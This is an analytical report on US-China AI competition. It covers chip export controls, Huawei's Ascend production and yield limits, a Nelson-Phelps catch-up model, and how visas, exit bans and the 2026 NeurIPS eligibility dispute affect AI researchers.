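Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst quoted by Tao, expects the gap at the top to persist for some time but thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Z.ai is trying to save compute as well. In November it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Z.ai has also partly opened its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips.

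## Do controls push a country to build its own chips, and can it catch up?

Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. When they can't, many buy from Huawei, so the export controls that hold back Chinese AI also bring customers to Chinese chipmakers. Critics think this makes the controls self-defeating. Supporters reply that extra customers do little to help a company that can't make enough good chips.

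### Customers and tools

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the critics' case to two House committees on December 1, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market where it could expand its scale, technologies and standards. He warned against repeating what he sees as an American mistake with 5G networks. In 2025 he had valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and said the restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors.

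His reasoning resembles an old argument for protecting young industries. A new chipmaker has to pay for designs, factories and software before it has much to sell, and it struggles to raise that money if everyone prefers the established brand. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a trade blockade during the Napoleonic Wars that led French companies to take up mechanized cotton spinning, with lasting benefits for French industry. However, a spinning machine was much easier to build than a modern chip.

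Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he said in July 2026. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind because it can't overcome the controls, which is evidence that they work. McGuire acknowledged in a CFR interview, though, that Chinese industry has caught up in technologies where people thought it could not.

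According to *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Huang and the lawmakers who attack him have much the same goal, to keep America ahead.

A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on advanced chipmaking machines and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Washington has to choose between slowing China's chipmakers and slowing its AI developers. If it only wanted to hurt Huawei, it would sell Chinese companies all the Nvidia chips they wanted and refuse them the tools to make their own, but Chinese AI developers would then have far more compute. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute in one year than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029.

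Beijing also protects Huawei's market. After Washington approved the H200, Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips it had licenses for. In the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. Beijing had earlier refused the weaker H20, and it kept its restrictions after Washington offered better chips, which suggests that it prefers domestic ones. But McGuire had interpreted the H20 refusal as a negotiating tactic to get better chips, and Beijing may still be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

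China wanted its own chip industry long before the AI chip controls. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in chipmakers, and in 2018 Huawei released the first version of CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's programming software. The controls probably made Beijing more determined, but nobody can measure by how much.

### Huawei since 2019

In 2019 the United States added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. As a result, according to *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), Huawei lost Google's services on its phones and developed its own operating system. It also lost access to the newest chips from TSMC and Samsung, which reduced its market share.

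Huawei's AI chips seemed to be catching up for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese chips in 2018 but only three times as fast by the time of Huawei's Ascend 910C. However, the 910C depended on the dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC, and analysts who took one apart also found South Korean memory. The next Ascend, the 950, depends much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC and does fewer calculations per second than the 910C.

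In a 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Nvidia's best chip of 2026 is almost seven times as fast as the 950, and the ratio will be about 17 by 2027. These ratios use a different number format from the earlier threefold figure, so they aren't strictly comparable with it, but Huawei has clearly fallen further behind Nvidia since it had to start relying on Chinese factories.

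Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. McGuire's most generous forecast for Huawei, made a year earlier, was 4 percent. Still, Huawei's 2026 output equals nearly a third of the compute that Chinese developers had at the start of 2026, so it matters a great deal in China, even though it hardly threatens Nvidia elsewhere.

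Huawei's statements support both sides. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chip production. In the autumn of 2026, Huawei executive Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huang's theory implies this result, but Beijing's limits on Nvidia's sales would have had the same effect.

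Huawei now expects its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). Huawei aims to double performance with each generation, so the 960 should roughly match the H100, more than four years after the H100 came out. Huawei also admitted it can't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

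### Yields, memory and lithography

Huawei's difficulties start with yield, the share of chips that come out of the factory without a fatal defect. If defects fall randomly on a silicon wafer, then:

yield = e^(−D × area)

Here D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. The formula explains why the 950 has smaller processor dies than the 910C. Each 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and each 950 has two of about 400. SMIC's defect rate is not public, but suppose it is 0.2 per square centimeter. About 26 percent of the larger dies would then work, and about 45 percent of the smaller ones. A wafer of the smaller dies would yield 70 percent more usable silicon, but each chip would be slower.

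The most urgent shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without fast memory, an AI chip is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026.

Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Roughly 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and the other 750,000 will use a slower kind that Chinese factories can make in bulk. Huawei designed the chips with slower memory for reading a user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic.

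The memory shortage should ease, because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding fast. By 2028 Nvidia may have only 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times. But Nvidia's chips will by then do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from about three times, so with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's compute output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

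Chip speed depends heavily on lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. American and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns. This takes longer, costs more and leaves more room for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made replacements for the advanced machines until after 2030.

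Washington may soon tighten this restriction. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would ban ASML from selling China even the older type of lithography machine that SMIC relies on, deep ultraviolet immersion.

Huawei has two main ways to compensate for its weak chips. It plans to stack layers of circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area, but the first Ascend chip with this design is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. It also connects many more chips into a single system. Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips, and Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192. Congestion can delay data moving between distant parts of such a system, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well its systems limit these delays.

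Huang's argument looks strongest on software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But Huawei learns what to fix from every failure like this. Nvidia's software became good largely because the most demanding AI labs kept finding its faults, and the export controls now push Chinese labs to do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks this could speed up Huawei's progress, although it sees only early signs so far.

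Huawei is also more competitive for running models (inference) than for training them. If the 950 version with fast memory sells for about $20,000, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 chip. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao said that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks, and that a long halt in H200 sales could speed up the switch to domestic chips. But one of them, Xiang Ligang, said the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

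In an optimistic forecast, where China's output of memory wafers grows faster than analysts expect, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but four to six times all the compute China had at the start of 2026. China could therefore fall further behind and still have enough compute to train models far more capable than today's.

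### How controls affect firms

The best evidence that controls stimulate innovation comes from an American rule of 2007, which restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. Officials drafted a list of 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues tracked Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods and compared them with firms that had imported only the dropped goods.

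The first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent. Its total imports of these goods fell by 55 percent, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. But the same firms raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled goods as before.

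These results only partly support Huang. A patent doesn't show that a product is as good as the import it replaces, and a firm that has to invent what it used to buy may be worse off. The rule also applied to many ordinary industrial goods, which are easier to reproduce than an advanced lithography machine.

Economists who studied the Entity List got mixed results. Cao and colleagues compared 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and firms with many patents of their own lost less. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listed manufacturers' research intensity rose by about 17 percent the next year. Research intensity usually means spending as a share of sales, so it can rise because sales fall.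 *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) compared matched firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in either research spending or intensity.

Part of the disagreement may come from the type of control. The 2007 rule took away particular goods, and firms could develop substitutes. The Entity List targets a whole company, and as a result listed firms seem to have lost American research partners they couldn't easily replace.

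The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, and fell in fields that use it. If the pattern holds in AI, where chipmakers are the suppliers and model developers are the users, controls would increase Chinese innovation in chips and reduce it in models, which is roughly what both sides of the debate claim.

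Sanctions also hurt American firms. Those that had worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents after sanctions hit their field. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Matteo Crosignani and others, who found that American suppliers of restricted Chinese firms lost stock value, bank loans, profits and jobs.

### China's leverage

The Soviet Union had few ways to punish the West for its embargo, but China has many, according to Galeev and Sastry, because chipmakers around the world depend on Chinese supplies, especially rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make the memory chips and chipmaking machines that China needs most, also sell a lot to China. Washington needs both countries' help to enforce its controls, and Galeev and Sastry quote a former head of BIS who compared acting alone to "damming half the river."

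Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from fully committing to strict controls. This could be the worst outcome for the United States, because Beijing would continue to build its own industry while loopholes let Chinese developers keep much of their access to American chips.

China's limits on rare earth exports have the same weakness as America's export controls. Both give their targets a reason to find alternatives, and both work only until the targets find them. Laura Alfaro and other economists, whose study Liu and colleagues summarize, found that China's 2010 cut to its rare earth export quotas led to new sources of supply and to innovation in the industries around the world that use rare earths.

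China's home market also gives it an advantage that the Soviet Union lacked. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate that Tao cites. Chinese chipmakers can earn money and find faults in their chips by selling at home, even without foreign buyers.

Huawei also wants foreign customers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei is exploring. The November 2026 rule could help it in Malaysia, where most buyers now need an American license for Nvidia's chips. But as long as Huawei can't meet demand at home, selling chips abroad leaves fewer for Chinese developers.

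### A model of catching up

Economists have a simple model of how a follower catches up with a leader. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed it in 1966 to explain why countries with better-educated workers adopt new technology faster. Let T be the leader's level of technology and A the follower's. The leader advances at a constant rate g, and each year the follower closes a share φ of the gap:

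growth of T per year = g × T

growth of A per year = φ × (T − A)

A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, so it grows quickly. As it gets closer, there is less left to copy and it slows down. Eventually it grows exactly as fast as the leader and stays a fixed proportion behind. To find that proportion, divide the second equation by A, which gives the follower's growth rate as φ × (T/A − 1). Setting this equal to g gives:

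T/A = 1 + g/φ

The leader was at the follower's current level some years ago. Since the leader grows as e^(g × years), the time lag is:

lag in years = ln(1 + g/φ) / g

In this model, g is a continuous growth rate, unlike the yearly growth factor in the earlier compute formula. At g = 1.1, the leader's level triples each year, because e^1.1 is about 3. Language models have been getting more efficient at about that rate. The value of φ is harder to observe. At φ = 2, the follower would close half of the gap in about four months if the leader stopped improving.

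| Case | g | φ | T/A | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.1 | 2 | 1.55 | About 5 months |
| Follower copies half as fast | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | About 8 months |
| Leader advances twice as fast | 2.2 | 2 | 2.1 | About 4 months |

Export controls, visa refusals and safeguards against distillation all aim to lower φ. If they halve it, the follower falls another three months behind. If the leader instead doubles its speed, the lag shrinks from about five months to four, but the leader goes from 1.55 times as advanced as the follower to 2.1 times, because it now makes more progress in four months than it used to make in five. A country's lag in months can therefore shrink while it falls further behind in capability.

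The lag is shorter than 1/φ years for any g, which allows a rough comparison between industries. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, so its φ must be below about 0.3. Chinese AI models trail by about seven months, so their φ must be below about 1.7, and it is about 1.2 if g is 1.1. On these numbers, Chinese companies copy AI models at least four times as fast as they copy AI chips. This is plausible because a developer can learn a lot from papers and other models' answers, while a chipmaker needs machines it can't buy.

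Forecasts for 2027 put the lag at up to nine months. With the same g, a lag that long would mean that φ had fallen by roughly 30 percent, to about 0.86.

In its basic form the model leaves out the very effect that critics of export controls worry about. The follower only copies, so it can never overtake. Suppose that its own research also raises its level by a rate m each year. The long-run ratio is then:

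T/A = 1 + (g − m)/φ

If controls cut φ from 2 to 1, the follower's own research would have to add m = 0.55, half the leader's growth rate, to restore the original gap. With m = 0.3, it would be more than six months behind instead of five. If m ever exceeds g, the follower overtakes the leader. Huang is in effect arguing that controls will raise m enough to offset the fall in φ. This hasn't happened yet in chips, where Huawei's gap with Nvidia is growing.

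The controls might also slow the leader's growth. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, and a company with less money for research may advance more slowly. But McGuire points out that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so the lost sales have probably not slowed it much so far.

Copying can also get harder as the gap widens, whereas in the model it gets easier. Soviet engineers copied IBM's computers for years without narrowing the gap. The model assumes that the follower sees each advance immediately, so any delay before the leader releases its AI models adds to the lag.

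### Does a small lead become decisive?

Many supporters of strict controls think a few months matter because AI can help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group calls this process "full" only when models build their successors without human help, which it says is not yet possible but may be near.

Anthropic and its allies think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute before that point, and that any delay in tightening controls could give China the lead. Huang and others see AI that helps with research as one more step in normal development.

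The Nelson-Phelps model can illustrate the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose AI researchers make the leader advance ten times as fast, so that g rises from 1.1 to 11, while φ stays at 2. The lag shrinks to two months, but the leader becomes 6.5 times as advanced as the follower. At its old speed, the leader would have needed about 20 months to build that advantage.

If AI also lets the follower copy ten times as fast, φ rises to 20. The leader is then 1.55 times as advanced as the follower, the same as before the speed-up, and the lag is about two weeks. So whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on whether AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's copying.

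There are good reasons to expect the leader to gain more from AI that speeds up research. With about 16 times as much training compute, the United States could run far more AI researchers than China. A lab with a model that greatly speeds up research also has a strong motive to keep it private, so rivals couldn't copy it. But the follower's AI systems can also study published work and reconstruct hidden methods. Running experiments and building chip factories also take time, however clever the researchers are, so progress may speed up by far less than ten times.

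The pace of AI progress affects how much Huawei's growth should worry American officials. Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to be competitive before 2030. If fully automated AI research arrives in the next two or three years and gives the leader a lasting advantage, the boost controls give Huawei will come too late to matter much. If AI advances steadily for decades, an independent Chinese chip industry could be the more important result of the controls.

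Anthropic has a second reason to want a longer lead. It supports speed limits on developing the most advanced AI because it considers full recursive self-improvement dangerous, and it thinks the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down as well. In the model, if the leader stopped completely for six months, an eight-month lead would shrink to about four months' worth of progress, and a five-month lead to about a month and a half. The real loss would be larger if the follower made its own discoveries during the pause.

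## What happens when AI researchers cannot move or work together?

Anyone can download DeepSeek's papers, but training a large model also takes tacit knowledge that comes with experience, such as how to keep a training run going and which ideas are worth testing.

That judgment is most valuable to a lab with few chips. Suppose a lab has ten ideas, only one of them good, and enough compute to test three. If it picks at random, it has a 30 percent chance of finding the good one. If a researcher who has watched similar ideas fail elsewhere can rule out five of the bad ones, the chance rises to 60 percent. Without that researcher, the lab would need twice as much compute to do as well.

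Governments can keep this judgment from spreading by refusing visas, banning travel or discouraging joint research. In Nazi Germany, losing scientists harmed departments for much longer than losing buildings did. The friction between the United States and China since the late 2010s has been far milder, but economists have measured its effects in both countries.

### The investigations of 2018

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage. Three months earlier the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had begun to investigate scientists' ties to China. Few of the China Initiative cases involved espionage charges, and many concerned researchers who had not reported Chinese posts or income while they received federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) counts about 150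 academic scientists whom the government openly investigated and two dozen whom it prosecuted. One of those prosecuted was Gang Chen, a former head of MIT's mechanical engineering department. Prosecutors later dropped his case, and the Justice Department ended the China Initiative in early 2022.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, studied how these measures affected researchers in China. They compared researchers who had often written papers with Americans but never with Europeans to those who had often written with Europeans but never with Americans. Covid closed China's borders to both Americans and Europeans, so it should have hurt the two groups about equally. After 2018, yearly citations of the researchers with American partners fell 6 percent relative to the other group, and their papers in top journals fell about 9 percent. The total number of papers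 they wrote fell only slightly.

The loss was greatest for the most productive researchers, for fields that Americans dominated and for people whose American co-authors had led the work. Aghion and colleagues also estimated that the Chinese authors lost about as many papers in top journals as we would expect if they could not have written any of their joint papers without their American colleague. That is four times the loss we might expect if a four-person team that lost one member wrote a quarter fewer papers.

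Part of the drop in citations may come from lost attention rather than worse research, because an American co-author brings American readers. But the Chinese researchers also published fewer papers in top journals and replaced their American partners with people who had weaker publication records, so lost attention can't explain everything.

By a rough calculation, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, rather than 60,000, which would have matched European researchers. Their total output of papers was only about 4 percent lower, and the number of top papers kept growing. Aghion and colleagues conclude that China has become largely self-sustaining in research. They also cite a similarly designed study by Li and Wang that found a considerably smaller loss.

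### Which side lost more?

The NIH investigations hurt American scientists too. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues) examines the publications of more than 113,000 US scientists from 2015 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with partners in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. Scientists with partners in China became less productive once the investigations began, most of all in fields with a lot of NIH money and many Chinese partners. ABC 17 News reports that the impact of their work, measured by citations, fell by 10 percent. According to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, the US and China both published less in the affected fields in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world did, so one country's losses were not simply the other's gains.

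In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used CVs that researchers post on a public website to compare students with Chinese names to other students, before and after relations between the United States and China began to worsen in 2016. By 2019, students of Chinese descent had become 15 percent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who did had become 4 percent less likely to stay afterward. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The change also occurred among students of Chinese descent who did not come from China, so general hostility probably deterred people even when no visa rule applied to them.

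Chinese scientists also relied less on American research. The share of their references going to American papers fell by 4 to 7 percent after 2016, and by 10 to 12 percent for recent papers, with British research as the comparison. These declines are far smaller than the 85 percent drop between enemy camps in the First World War. American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before.

Whether China or the United States lost more depends on what we count. Aghion and colleagues think the loss per affected researcher was about the same in both countries, but in 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers were working with Americans, while only 99,000 American researchers were working with Chinese partners. Flynn and colleagues found no significant drop in the number of papers by Chinese scientists who had relied on American work. Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, however, published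 2 to 6 percent less and became 7 percent more likely to stop publishing.

These results are consistent, because Aghion and colleagues found that the damage in China was mostly to the quality of papers, with little effect on their number. China lost some of its best research, while the United States lost students and some of its existing scientists' output. The American loss could last longer, because a student who started a doctorate in Toronto in 2019 may never work in a Californian lab.

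None of these studies is specific to AI, but joint work in AI has followed the same path. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that Chinese-American partnership in AI peaked in 2019. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, gives the same peak year for critical technologies in general, although the United States is still China's largest research partner. According to the title of a 2024 paper by AlShebli and others, cited in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026), the two countries produce more impactful AI research when they collaborate. Strong researchers may be more likely to find partners abroad, so collaboration itself probably has a smaller effect than such a comparison implies.

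### Where AI researchers train and work

The best data on AI researchers come from NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, traced the careers of its authors in 2019 and 2022. The Economist then applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines its results with those in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

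| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Stayed in China, among those with a first degree from there | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The American share shrank mainly because China trained and kept more researchers. Departures from the United States contributed much less. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three had moved to other countries.

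The NeurIPS figures probably overstate China's position at the frontier, because Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. But other conferences show a similar pattern. At a global AI conference covered in The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers, and American institutions for about 32 percent.

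If a complete break left each country with only the researchers who took their first degree there, Chinese institutions would keep about nine-tenths of their 2025 authors and American ones about a third. If half of all 2025 authors took their first degree in China and 68 percent of those stayed, the ones who stayed make up 34 percent of all authors, while 37 percent of all authors work at Chinese institutions. At American institutions, only about 35 percent of authors have an American first degree, and about as many have a Chinese one. American companies may depend less on Chinese graduates than American universities do. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included marketing and design staff.

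### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek shows how far a company can get with researchers trained mostly at home. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston analyzed the 223 researchers credited on its first five major papers, and the following June the Hoover Institution (2026) extended the study to seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could trace, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

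Foreign experience was more common at the center of the project. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten are known to have stayed at Chinese institutions throughout. The 80 authors with American affiliations also had the most citations, averaging 4,108 each. The median for the whole group was 681, but comparing an average with a median exaggerates the difference, because a few highly cited researchers can raise an average a great deal.

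The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that 24 percent of DeepSeek contributors had American ties, and that 63 percent of those had spent only one year in the United States. Both findings can be true, because a visiting year at an American university counts as an affiliation but doesn't produce a degree. A single year may be enough to learn how a leading group chooses its problems, so these short visits could be more valuable than they look on a CV.

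### Recruitment abroad, then and now

During the Cold War, Soviet computer designers rarely worked alongside Western engineers. The best-known exceptions were Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American electrical engineers who had belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. They fled in 1950 as the FBI closed in on the group, worked in Prague, and then moved to Leningrad in the mid-1950s. Under the names Joseph Berg and Philip Staros, they led a team that designed small computers for military and industrial use. In 1962 they helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to build a national center for microelectronics at Zelenograd, near Moscow. They lost much of their influence after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

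The two men's success shows how much a couple of experienced engineers could contribute to an isolated industry. But the Soviet Union got them only because they were fleeing arrest, and it couldn't staff a whole industry that way.

China can openly recruit researchers from abroad. Its Qiming Plan offers those who return salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Chinese companies hire abroad too. Liang Mong-song, formerly a senior research manager at TSMC, became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, recently became chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent. Yang Zhilin returned to China after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI.

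Chinese researchers could also learn from a foreign company without leaving the country. According to the Stanford Review opinion piece *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, the important AI papers from China used to come from Microsoft's research lab there. One was the 2016 paper on ResNet, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical to train.

About a tenth of Soviet mathematicians left when the country's borders opened. More Chinese AI researchers, by contrast, are now returning home. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. Early-career researchers told The Economist that jobs, interesting work and family outweighed long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies.

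### Visas and exit permits

The US government has made it harder for Chinese researchers to enter the United States. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 his second administration introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers, though it exempted most people who were already in the country. A leading AI company can afford the fee for a star researcher, but a university or small startup often can't.

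Universities have also turned applicants away. In 2025 Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. A computer scientist at a leading public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking, China's top universities, had become very hard to find. Chinese universities have improved a lot, so visa rules and suspicion explain only part of the decline.

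The Chinese government, meanwhile, has made it harder for AI researchers to leave the country. Officials have long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and managers of state companies. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* says that some prominent DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Bloomberg reports that since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to go abroad.

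The restrictions tightened in September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports new rules that let the authorities ban people from leaving on grounds of industrial security. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) adds that engineers, startup founders and other specialists could be affected. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed permission to leave, even for short trips. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same report, notes that Beijing is now managing private-sector staff as national security assets. The general rules are public, but the family restrictions rest on anonymous sources.

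Beijing's fear of losing people and technology grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. The government made Meta undo the deal. But travel limits could make China lose some of the people it wants to keep. Bloomberg points out that ambitious researchers may decide to leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. Researchers already abroad may hesitate to return for fear they won't be able to leave again. So far the rules cover far fewer people than Soviet travel bans did, and it's too early to measure their effect on research.

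### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 a legal mistake nearly kept some of China's largest AI companies out of NeurIPS, the field's main conference. On March 23 the organizers published a handbook that excluded papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered many more organizations than the law required, including Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk.

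The organizers reversed the rule four days later. NeurIPS (2026) apologizes and blames a miscommunication with its lawyers. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals" (people and organizations with whom Americans generally may not do business) and anyone the organizers reasonably believe is affiliated with them.

American law has been fairly lenient toward scientific publishing. In 2004, the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

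The dispute continued after the organizers apologized on March 27. That day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential state-backed body, announced that it would stop paying for scientists to attend NeurIPS 2026. Under CAST's *Statement* (2026), papers accepted there will also no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects, though Chinese societies may still recognize their academic value. CAST kept this position after the reversal. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

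The original error would have isolated a limited number of institutions for a few days. The Chinese response lasted longer and discouraged a much larger group of researchers, most of whom the American rule had never covered. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on December 6, and its final list of authors should give a first indication of how many stayed away.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of tighter limits point out that scientists and engineers can pass on secrets as well as skills. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) quotes the Justice Department as saying that about 60 percent of its trade-secret theft cases had some connection to China. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working for Chinese companies. One person who shares an unpublished training method could save a rival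 months of experiments.

The 60 percent figure is weak evidence of how many researchers steal secrets, because it counts cases, not people, and investigators who look hardest at China will find more cases there. The China Initiative is also a poor model for preventing theft. It put much of its effort into paperwork offenses and university scientists, who publish most of their work anyway, while the most valuable AI secrets are inside companies.

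Supporters also argue that American universities are training a rival's workforce. The Hoover Institution found that about 70 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors ended up in China, but it sampled people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, and we would expect most of them to be there. Sheehan and Zhuang started with Chinese researchers in the United States and found that nearly nine stayed for each one who went to China. Their sample is a better guide to what the United States gets from admitting such people, though it covers only researchers already established by 2019, and recent graduates may be more likely to leave.

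Even when most foreign researchers stay, the few who leave can be a large loss if they are exceptional. Sheehan and Zhuang say that the ten who went to China tended to be very influential. One of them was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, a company that might not exist without his American doctorate. Nobody could have known from his visa application that he would found it, and a ban that kept him out would also have kept out most of the 87 who stayed, 41 of whom now work for American companies.

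Refusing visas also may not stop people from getting the training. Many of the students who avoided the United States after 2016 went to other English-speaking countries, and more than half of DeepSeek's traceable authors never needed to leave China. Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that the United States would have to spend heavily to replace the graduate students and laboratory work that openness has supplied, and finds little evidence that it is doing so.

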